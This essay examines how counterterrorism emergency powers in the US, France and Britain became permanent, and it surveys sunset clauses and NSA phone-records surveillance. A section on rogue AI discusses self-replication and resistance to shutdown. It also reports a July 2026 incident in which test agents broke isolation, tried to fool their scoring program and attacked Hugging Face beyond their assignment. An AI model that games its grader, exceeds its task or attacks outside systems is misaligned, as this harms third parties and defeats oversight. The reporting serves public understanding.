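# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of permanent threat-management regimes

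## Threats that are managed and never declared over

A threat-management regime is the set of laws, agencies and routines a state uses to hold a threat at a tolerable level, with no planned end. Most states run several. Customs officers inspect livestock and seeds for disease every day, navies patrol shipping lanes against pirates, and security teams patch software against criminals who will attack again. None of them expect to finish. Losses stay low enough for ordinary life to go on, and people come to regard the effort as part of what government does.

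Other responses to danger have a recognisable end. A war between states can end in a surrender or a treaty, after which armies demobilise and censorship stops. A criminal investigation can end in a verdict. A disaster response gives way to recovery as the water goes down, the governor lifts the evacuation order and people rebuild. The end is not always clear-cut (the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty followed), but an outsider can usually check whether it has come. People put up with curfews, searches and secrecy partly on the understanding that they will get their old rights back, and a visible end gives them a date on which to ask for those rights.

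Most threat management restricts liberty very little. A traveller stopped for a seed inspection, for example, may lose an apple. Problems arise when the threat is hidden among people or inside the machines they own, because officials can then find it only by watching many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Counterterrorism after 2001

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The government responded with the War on Terror, which combined military campaigns and clandestine operations abroad with large changes to law at home. Nine days after the attacks, President George W. Bush told Congress that the war would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been found, stopped and defeated. Nobody could ever verify that this condition, taken literally, had been met. Al-Qaeda had no capital to occupy and no government that could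 order its followers to stop. Affiliates in several countries took up its name, and Islamic State grew out of the one in Iraq. American forces killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in May 2011, and Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019. Either event could have served as the end of the war, but neither did, and the national emergency that Bush had proclaimed in September 2001 continued after both.

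A year without a major attack does not show whether the threat has ended, because it could reflect either success or a lull while some group prepares. An official who reads the quiet as success and cuts back will be blamed if an attack follows, while one who wrongly reads it as a lull will probably never find out. An attack counts as proof that the threat remains, so almost any course of events supports continuing the measures.

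Congress could repeal the authorisation of military force that it passed in September 2001, which has no expiry date, and a president can end a national emergency with a signature. But no office has a duty to determine whether the threat is over, and there is no agreed measure for deciding this.

Laperruque (2026) put eight questions to nine specialists for *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11*. All nine rated terrorism a lower national security priority than in the years just after the attacks. All nine also thought that the "imperial presidency", in which the president acts with little check from the other branches of government, had grown much stronger. The sample is small and includes several people from organisations that campaign for civil liberties, and retired intelligence officials might have answered differently. One respondent, the journalist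 Spencer Ackerman, objected to the question about priorities because the government had just redefined terrorism and was pursuing the new version intensely. If officials can redefine the threat, the regime can continue even after the original threat has been defeated.

### The liberties at issue and the three tests

Four liberties recur in disputes over such regimes. Privacy is a person's control over who may see their letters, movements, purchases and searches. Expression covers speaking, publishing and reading. Association is the freedom to join a mosque, a union or a party without having to explain it to an official. Due process is the right to learn what the state alleges, to see the evidence and to answer it before an impartial judge. Secret watchlists seriously weaken due process, because travellers who cannot find out why officials listed them have no specific allegations to contest.

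Human-rights law lets states restrict most of these liberties under certain conditions. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 even allow a state to suspend some of its obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Lawyers have drawn three tests from such clauses and from the rules on everyday restrictions.

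- Necessity: the measure answers a real need, and nothing milder would do the job. If a warrant for one suspect's phone records would serve, collecting everyone's records fails.
- Proportionality: the gain outweighs the harm. Searching every house in a city might be the only way to find a bomb-maker and still cost too much.
- Temporariness: the measure lapses when the situation that justified it does.

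American courts mostly use different terms, asking whether a search is reasonable or whether a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, but they consider many of the same issues.

An open-ended threat puts the most pressure on temporariness, and there the law is softer than one might expect. The United Nations committee that oversees the Covenant holds that emergency measures must be exceptional and temporary. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial after 2001, the judges observed that their case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, though its length might bear on proportionality. (They found the detention disproportionate anyway, because it applied to foreigners only.)

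Whether an emergency measure is proportionate depends partly on how long it lasts. A court may accept a week of house searches but not ten years of them, and a judge who rules on the first day cannot know which of the two the ruling will permit. Emergency powers usually pass into ordinary, lasting law or practice, which legal scholars call normalisation. *Emergency's Challenges*, a chapter in a series on comparative law, discusses both normalisation and the related problem of how easily governments can manipulate the word "emergency".

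### Rogue AI

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operator, possibly on hardware they do not own. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. That criticism is fair for much of the news coverage, but it does not apply to a definition based on control, which requires no claim about what the system wants.

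A runaway AI system can be hard to stop because it can be copied. An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems) can start another copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *rogue replication* for cases in which agents, meaning AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown. The copies would outlive their task and be spread across systems with no common authority able to switch them all off. Even people who want to delete a model may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. Once weights have been shared, it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody has copied them further, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

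Eradicating rogue AI would mean removing every copy and knowing that none was left, whereas suppression keeps it scarce and weak by continuous effort. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), persistence becomes practical when copies start up faster than defenders take them down. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a replicator spreading over cheap household devices to double in a matter of days. If doubling takes three days, the population grows by about 26% a day, and defenders must remove roughly a fifth of all running copies every day to hold it level. If they remove more, the population shrinks, but if they then stop, a single overlooked copy could become a thousand within a month.

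Eradication could also require harmful measures. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND study by Vermeer (2025) that explores options as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which would disrupt electronics on the ground, and attempts to shut down the global internet. Milder containment would leave doubt about whether the rogue AI was gone. An AI that survived would probably stay hidden, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), and the lack of visible activity would tempt people to switch the disabled infrastructure back on. Counterterrorism officials are familiar with such quiet periods. A policy of suppression assumes that the threat will persist, and the AI company Anthropic, where Zhou and Freeman did their work, already recommends preparing for that possibility. It advises hardening systems against replicators and also getting ready for "a world where they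 are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

### The July 2026 incident

Until the summer of 2026 this was mostly a subject for specialists. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, running them as agents that were supposed to be sealed off from one another and from the internet. The fullest outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

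Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. According to the summary of their logged reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked. In the logs, agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. The attack weakened on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish.

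OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, according to its technical report. Staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company went public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and running of the model chiefly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed the delay among the report's main takeaways. OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when an alert led staff to similar activity inside the company, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.

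METR acknowledges limits to its account. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, and the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

The incident entered political debate within weeks. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it in a September essay calling for slower development and warned that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be six to twelve months away. President Trump assured the public that "we always have something to stop them". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the remark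 and points out that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. There is now also a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

Some security specialists think the alarm is misplaced. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents did what they had been trained to do under extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. The cause matters for civil liberties. If a careless owner was at fault, familiar remedies such as better security, liability and inspection of a few companies are enough, and nobody needs to watch anyone else's machines. The case for wider powers rests on a different scenario, in which an AI system gets itself running on outside hardware and its developer can no longer unplug it. Anthony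 Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, described that scenario in the same report.

### What anyone knows about persistence

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI system that did this and kept going. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened, from full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, which were still hypothetical when it was written in October. The July agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but OpenAI could still switch off the models behind them. Anthropic's models have also been involved in cybersecurity incidents. The company found no single root cause when it assessed them, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

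The abilities a model would need for a full escape have developed fast. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying them onto new compute and persisting there for long periods. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described persistence against shutdown as seen only in certain laboratory settings, and noted that models could not reliably get past cloud providers' identity checks. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported successful replication in controlled tests. That result is as relevant to people who might launch such agents deliberately as to agents acting unprompted.

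The October work by Zhou and Freeman considered whether AI models could replicate on television boxes rather than in data centres. Small models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), could already complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026, with working replicators possible soon after. This forecast is an extrapolation, and the simplified tests leave out active defenders.

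It is also unknown how often a system that could replicate would do so without anyone telling it to, and whether anybody would notice. More laboratory work may not settle either question. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of models involved in the attack, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. OpenAI was searching its own computers, whereas a government would have to look for copies on millions of privately owned devices. The government would be far less able to announce that none remained, and would have to decide how closely to watch those devices and for how long.

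Counterterrorism offers a quarter-century of evidence on whether a permanent threat produces permanent powers. Whether rogue AI would be another such case depends on how long the threat lasts and which powers governments adopt to suppress it.

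## Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

It is easy to miss an emergency power becoming normal. A government may renew a temporary measure year after year until officials plan on having it. A legislature may copy the measure into a statute with no end date before letting the emergency lapse. Or government lawyers may interpret an old law to cover enemies its drafters never considered, without any change to its text, so there may be no record of a vote.

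The Irish lawyer Fionnuala Ní Aoláin examined the problem as the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism. Her *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) describes the usual legislative model, in which special powers lapse when the crisis ends. In practice, however, states absorb their emergency statutes into ordinary law, where nobody considers them exceptional any longer.

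### A quarter-century of renewals

President Bush proclaimed a national emergency on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. The proclamation allowed him to call up reservists and keep soldiers serving past their agreed terms. Nine days later he declared a second emergency in Executive Order 13224, under which the State Department and the Treasury can label people and groups as terrorists and freeze their assets.

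Congress wrote the rules for declaring national emergencies in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four were still in force, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Each house of Congress is also supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

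On paper, every American emergency has a yearly expiry date and a half-yearly review. But every president since Bush has renewed the 2001 emergency, and Donald Trump did so for the 25th year in a row in September 2026, according to *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026). The Act requires no evidence for a renewal, and the stated grounds are very short. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), Trump justified another year with the words "the terrorist threat continues", and he used the same words in 2026.

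For more than forty years after the National Emergencies Act passed in 1976, neither house of Congress voted on ending an emergency, partly because the voting rule changed. The Act originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without presenting its resolution to the president. Since 1985 a resolution to end an emergency has therefore needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared in order to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him was 248 to 181, well short of two-thirds.

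Yearly renewals can keep an emergency in force for much longer than 25 years. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump extended the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 into its 48th year, partly on the ground that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

Some emergencies do end. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, lists declarations under the Act, including emergencies over Panama (1988 to 1990), Libya (1986 to 2004) and Iraq (1990 to 2004). Each concerned a single government. American troops had removed two of them, and Libya's had agreed to give up its weapons programmes. For Iraq the change was partly nominal, because in 2003 Bush had declared a new emergency about the country's reconstruction. An emergency about terrorism in general has no comparable end point.

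### France copies its emergency into law

On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers acting for Islamic State killed 130 people in and around Paris. Around midnight President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under an Act that France had passed in 1955 for the conflict in Algeria. The Act allows a prefect, the state's representative in each *département*, to order a house search or confine someone to their home without asking a judge. Extending the state of emergency beyond twelve days required Parliament's approval, and on 19 November the National Assembly voted for an extension by 551 votes to 6.

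Five more extensions followed. In *The State of Emergency in France*, Hennette Vauchez (2018) reviewed the debates and found that Parliament never tried to shorten the period the government wanted. In July 2016, after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, Parliament granted six months when the government had asked for three.

Members of Parliament had poor information when they cast these votes. Each time, the government told the Council of State that the danger persisted. The Council, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, agreed on the basis of that information, and members of Parliament then relied on its opinion. Neither checked the government's assessment independently. From the second extension onwards, the Council warned that an emergency must be temporary, but it never advised against an extension.

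Parliament also made the Act harsher than the version France had first used in Algeria. Police could now copy data from phones and computers during a search. A prefect could confine people at home for up to twelve hours a day and make them report to a police station up to three times a day. The authorities took about 10,000 measures in two years, including more than 4,400 house searches and 754 house arrests.

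Emmanuel Macron, who became president in May 2017, promised to end the emergency. On 3 October the Assembly approved, by 415 votes to 127, a bill giving prefects lasting versions of four of the main emergency powers. Macron signed it into law on 30 October, and the emergency ended on 1 November. Prefects can now close places of worship, set up security zones, have homes searched, and confine suspects to a town and require them to report regularly to the police.

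The copied powers are narrower than the original emergency powers. A judge must authorise a home search beforehand, a confined suspect can move around at least a whole municipality, and the powers can be used only to prevent terrorism. Hennette Vauchez calls the French case a textbook example of normalisation but acknowledges that other lawyers stress these differences. Later events support her reading. Parliament had set the four powers to expire on 31 December 2020, but it extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent that month.

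Supporters of each extension pointed to the courts as a safeguard. To assess this safeguard, Hennette Vauchez and other researchers at the University of Paris Nanterre collected all 775 administrative court decisions on emergency measures between November 2015 and January 2017. The measures are confidential, so the collection covers only people who sued, who may not be typical.

In December 2015 the Council of State announced a strict standard, under which a measure had to be suitable, necessary and proportionate. The courts applied it unevenly and often used a looser one. In 49.6% of the decisions the judges referred to "white notes", which are unsigned, undated memos from the intelligence services. Hennette Vauchez found no clear standard for when a judge should believe them. One prefect ordered the search of a cinema in a small northern town. The manager had converted to Islam, wore a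 beard and a djellaba, and prayed at the local mosque. A court annulled the order a year later because the prefect had cited only a general context of terrorist threat.

Around 9% of the plaintiffs were political activists. In a case about climate protesters, the Council of State had accepted that prefects could use the powers against people they did not suspect of terrorism, as long as the emergency lasted.

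Constitutional review did not help much either. Sixty members of either house can refer a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect, but Prime Minister Manuel Valls urged them not to, and nobody did. People subject to the measures later brought challenges. In eight of the nine rulings Hennette Vauchez lists, the Council found some provision unconstitutional. But it nearly always postponed the effect of its decision, so the provision stayed in force for months longer and the people who had won their case gained nothing from the ruling.

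### Sixty words from September 2001

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Bush signed it four days later. Its operative sentence, about sixty words long, permits force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks of 11 September, or harboured those who did. The White House had first asked for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, and Congress had refused. The main limit in the text was the required connection to the 11 September attacks.

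Lawyers and judges loosened that connection in steps. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the power to use force includes the power to detain enemy fighters. The government had also begun to claim authority over "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, a phrase that does not appear in the authorisation. Federal courts accepted the claim in cases about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and at the end of 2011 Congress wrote the phrase into a law on detention.

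The executive branch defines an associated force as an organised armed group that has joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners. In 2016 it applied that definition to al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist in 2001. Islamic State was harder to fit under the definition, because al-Qaeda had disowned it in February 2014. When President Barack Obama began bombing it later that year, his administration argued that it was still the Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda under a new name. In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a draft authorisation for force against Islamic State, with a three-year limit. Neither house voted on it, and the bombing continued under the 2001 law.

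The lawyers' wider reading of the 2001 statute has some merit, because armed groups split and rename themselves, and a law tied to al-Qaeda's membership in 2001 would have been useless within a few years. But legislators who voted three days after the attacks did not consider a campaign in Somalia fifteen years later, and their successors have mostly avoided voting on one. Ní Aoláin notes that an authorisation of this kind can also be understood as permanent emergency legislation. The wider reading is now so familiar that a footnote in her report attributes the phrase "associated forces" to the 2001 statute, which does not contain it.

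### Britain's temporary Act

Britain made an emergency law permanent before the September 2001 attacks. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The following week the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, brought the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill to Parliament and called its powers draconian. It became law on 29 November after an all-night debate, and its powers were to last six months. Police could hold a terrorist suspect for two days, or for up to seven with the Home Secretary's approval. The Home Secretary could also bar people, including some British citizens, from Great Britain without a trial.

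Parliament renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974, replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and renewed those too, normally once a year. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s and lost every time. From 1984 police could also use the arrest powers against people they suspected of international terrorism, although Parliament had passed the original Act in response to Irish republican bombing.

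The Terrorism Act 2000 ended the yearly renewals by making most of the powers permanent. Parliament passed it in July 2000, during an IRA ceasefire, two years after the Good Friday peace agreement and more than a year before the September 11 attacks, so panic does not explain it. In a 1996 official inquiry, the judge Lord Lloyd had recommended permanent legislation even if peace came to Northern Ireland. The new Act was milder in some ways. It removed the power to exclude citizens and required judicial officers, instead of the Home Secretary, to approve longer detention. But it applied to violence for any political, religious or ideological cause, so it reached far more people than the 1974 law had. Parliament then raised the seven-day limit on detention to 14 days in 2003 and to 28 days in 2006.

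### The ratchet argument

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs used the image of a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, to explain why the American federal government grew in bursts during two world wars and the Depression and never shrank all the way back. Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin made a related argument about emergency law in *Law in Times of Crisis* (2006), so Ní Aoláin's later report for the United Nations is not independent support for the theory.

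1. In a crisis people are afraid and time is short, so legislators and judges accept powers that they would refuse in calmer times.
2. When the crisis fades, the government gives up some of these powers but not all of them. Officials have come to rely on them, courts have approved them, and the public has got used to them.
3. Whatever is left becomes the new normal, and people judge the next proposal against it.
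4. Another crisis comes, and the next expansion starts from the higher level.

If all four premises hold, powers accumulate over a series of crises even if nobody intended it. Votes of 420 to 1 and 551 to 6 support the first premise fairly well. The British detention limits fit the third, since an increase to 28 days looks smaller from 14 days than from the two days that police could order in 1974. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

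In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors who favour wide executive latitude in emergencies, object that nobody has convincingly explained why emergency powers would outlast the emergency. If voters grant a power out of fear, they should take it back when the fear passes. Habit and legal precedent do not explain why they would fail to, because inertia should hinder new powers during the crisis as much as it hinders repeal afterwards. Legislators who know that emergency powers tend to persist can also allow for that when they grant them. And a power may survive because people have found it useful, which would not be a failure of the system.

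History gives Posner and Vermeule some support. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had made it a crime to abuse the government in print, within about two years of the armistice. The camps that held Japanese Americans during the Second World War closed soon after it ended. If every war had left a permanent loss of liberty, Americans in 2001 should have had very little left, yet courts by then protected speech and the rights of suspects much better than they had in 1917. (The Espionage Act of 1917, however, is still in force.)

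These points count against a ratchet that works everywhere and all the time. They are weaker where the law makes emergency powers easier to start and continue than to end, as American law does. The president can declare an emergency with one signature and renew it each year with another, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it against the president's wishes.

The asymmetry also has a more general cause. An attack is a shock large enough to overcome inertia, but a threat that fades gradually creates no comparable pressure for repeal. Politicians who fear being blamed for an attack after repeal have a further reason to keep the power in place, as do agencies that depend on it. Any of these could be the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule ask for. Their strength probably varies a good deal from one power to another, so the powers that did recede are worth examining.

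### Powers that receded

Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war against Iraq in the defence bill that Trump signed in December 2025. This is rather weak evidence against the idea that emergency powers, once granted, are hard to take back. The second authorisation lasted more than 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003. During that time the executive branch cited it for other purposes, including the strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. The Senate voted for repeal by 66 to 30 in March 2023, but the House did not take up the bill. The repeal also took little power from the president, since the 2001 authorisation remained in force.

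The COVID-19 pandemic is a much better counterexample. In 2020 governments closed schools, shops and borders and told whole populations to stay at home, which no counterterrorism law had come near. Most of these powers were gone within three years or so:

- Most of the temporary provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022.
- France's special regime for the health emergency ended in the summer of 2022.
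- The American national emergency ended in April 2023, after votes of 229 to 197 in the House and 68 to 23 in the Senate. President Joe Biden had opposed the resolution but signed it.

Some American states even left public health authorities with less power than they had before the emergency. By September 2021, the news service Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states whose legislatures had permanently weakened those powers.

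The pandemic supports Posner and Vermeule's argument, since the emergency powers ended as fear receded. But it differed from terrorism in two ways that made ending them easier. Almost everyone lived under the restrictions and knew what they were giving up, so there was a large constituency for repeal. Counterterrorism powers weigh most heavily on a minority (in France, on people whom officials linked to radical Islam), and the rest of the population may hardly notice them. The public could also follow the danger of the pandemic in daily counts of infections and deaths, whereas no government publishes a daily count of terrorist plots.

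This pattern fits Ní Aoláin's advice on ending emergencies. She argues that powers are least likely to persist when legislators tailor them to a specific, defined crisis, when domestic and international bodies oversee them closely, and when they are not hidden in ordinary law. The American emergencies over Panama and Libya met the first condition, but the emergency of September 2001 does not.

### What sunset clauses have done

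A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which in theory keeps emergency powers from becoming permanent by default. SECILE, an EU-funded research project, looked for such clauses in a United Nations database of terrorism laws. Vermeulen, Deering and McCarthy, in *Report on Legal Understandings of Impact, Legitimacy and Effectiveness in Counter-Terrorism*, found them in only five countries, all with common-law systems. Even there they were not standard. Only four of the more than fifty anti-terror laws Australia had passed contained one.

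The outcomes of the main cases are below, except for Sections 215 and 702, two American surveillance powers with a longer history of renewals and lapses.

| Power | Original term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: questioning and detention by the intelligence agency ASIO (2003) | 3 years | Parliament renewed it for ten years with more safeguards |
| Canada: preventive arrest and compulsory testimony (2001) | About 5 years | Both lapsed in 2007; Parliament restored them in 2013 |
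| India: Prevention of Terrorism Act (2002) | 3 years | A new government repealed it early, in 2004; Parliament passed broad new powers in 2008 with no expiry date |
| Britain: indefinite detention of foreign suspects (2001) | 15 months, extendable | The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against it in 2004; Parliament replaced it with control orders |
| Britain: control orders restricting suspects' movements (2005) | 1 year, extendable | Parliament kept renewing them until it substituted a milder scheme in 2011 |
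| Britain: detention for up to 28 days without charge (2006) | 1 year, extendable | It lapsed in January 2011, and the limit went back to 14 days |
| Britain: temporary Act on freezing terrorist assets (2010) | To the end of 2010 | A permanent Act replaced it about two weeks before it would have expired |
| United States: 16 provisions of the Patriot Act (2001) | About 4 years | Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 |

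Powers expired on schedule in only two of these eight cases, and one of those, Canada's, later returned. Elections and court rulings ended others. Vermeulen and colleagues warn that attacks, foiled plots and changes of government often matter more than the clause, which makes its separate effect hard to measure.

A sunset clause can do more than end a power. The legal scholar John Ip, whose criteria Vermeulen and colleagues use, distinguishes substantive from procedural success. A clause succeeds substantively if the law expires or changes considerably. It succeeds procedurally if legislators reconsider the law with better information or in a calmer atmosphere than when they passed it.

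Australia did well on the procedural test. The bill giving ASIO its new powers took 15 months to pass Parliament, and much of the argument was about whether to include a sunset clause. The law required a parliamentary committee to review the powers before they expired. The committee held four public hearings and received 113 submissions. The government accepted six of its 19 recommendations in full and six in part, and people subject to a warrant gained some protections. But the committee asked for a new expiry date after five and a half years, and the government chose ten. The government also refused to drop the rule that made it a crime to reveal that a warrant existed. In the first ten years of the scheme, ASIO used its questioning powers sixteen times and never applied for a detention warrant.

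In February 2007 the Canadian House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending preventive arrest and compulsory testimony, after the government failed to show convincingly that it needed them. One Liberal member said that the two provisions had "done nothing to fight against terrorism". When Parliament restored them six years later, it attached another five-year sunset clause.

British ministers could extend control orders more easily, by putting an order for another year to both houses, which could approve or reject it but not amend it. The law did not require a parliamentary committee to review the powers first, and Vermeulen and colleagues judge this arrangement a very weak form of sunset clause. The six French extensions each needed a full Act of Parliament, but they were even less informative because every body involved relied on the same government assessment.

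Nobody can calculate from these studies how often renewals are seriously contested, because Vermeulen and colleagues chose their five countries for their use of sunset clauses, and Ní Aoláin's report does not count outcomes. Still, the best-informed debates took place in Australia and Canada, where ministers could not extend the powers by order alone and the law had scheduled a review in advance.

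Sunset clauses can also do some harm. Congress attached expiry dates to only some parts of the Patriot Act, and Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman and a leading critic of the Act, saw "no rhyme or reason" in the selection. Searches that the suspect learns of only afterwards, for example, had no expiry date. Vermeulen and colleagues worry that giving some powers an expiry date makes the powers without one seem normal and no longer in need of review.

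A time limit may also make an emergency law easier to pass without changing the end result. Ní Aoláin describes states that pass an emergency law with a time limit, then move the same or equivalent powers into ordinary legislation without the word "emergency" in the title. Britain's rules on freezing terrorist assets went from a temporary Act to a permanent one in about ten months.

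## Two surveillance powers and their renewals

Two American surveillance powers have carried expiry dates for most of their existence, and Congress has now let both expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, under which the government collected Americans' phone records, lapsed in March 2020. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which it collects the messages of foreigners abroad, lapsed in June 2026. The phone-records programme had already shut down before its law lapsed, but the collection of messages continues.

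In bulk collection, an agency gathers everybody's records without suspecting anyone in particular and decides later which ones to look at. Under Section 702, officials instead target individual foreigners, but they also collect Americans' communications with them. Officials call this incidental collection because of how the communications arrive, regardless of how many there are or what agencies may do with them.

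### Everyone's phone records

Congress passed FISA in 1978 and created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve spying on foreign agents inside the United States. Its judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Section 215 let the FBI ask this court for an order to produce "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were relevant to such an investigation. Most readers would have taken "relevant" things to mean a suspect's phone bill or car-hire contract.

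The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had been collecting domestic phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's orders alone. In May 2006 government lawyers persuaded the court to approve the same collection under Section 215. They argued that all of the records were relevant because analysts cannot know in advance which calls link a terrorist to an accomplice and can find them only by searching a complete set. Under that reading, almost any record could count as relevant. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining the reading until August 2013. Senator Ron Wyden, who had seen the classified papers, warned colleagues in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government interpreted the Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining what he meant.

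The programme worked like this:

1. Phone companies sent the NSA a daily file of calls, with both numbers, the time and the duration, but not what anyone said.
2. The NSA kept each record for five years.
3. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number belonged to someone linked to a terrorist group could enter it as a "seed". A senior NSA official approved the seed, and no judge reviewed it.
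4. The analyst then received every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that second group too. The NSA called these steps three "hops".

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, calculated in 2014 that a single seed would lead to more than 420,000 numbers at the third hop if each number had 75 new contacts. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012.

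The NSA also broke the rules on seeds for years. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the agency had been comparing each day's incoming records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them had met the standard of suspicion.

The public found out on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a leaked court order to the phone company Verizon. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. That March, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Wyden at a public hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans.

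### What the phone records turned up

After the leak, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, defended the agency's surveillance by saying it had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. That figure covered both the phone records program and Section 702. The oversight board reviewed the classified cases and reported in January 2014 that it could not find one in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States or had led to the discovery of an unknown plot.

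In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it.

Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, objected to judging the programme by foiled plots. She argued that when investigators discover a plot abroad, they want to know quickly whether the plotters have contacts in the United States, and that ruling this out saves them time. This is a fair argument for fast access to phone records, but investigators can have that without the NSA keeping everyone's records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also rejected the government's reading of "relevant",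 calling it unprecedented.

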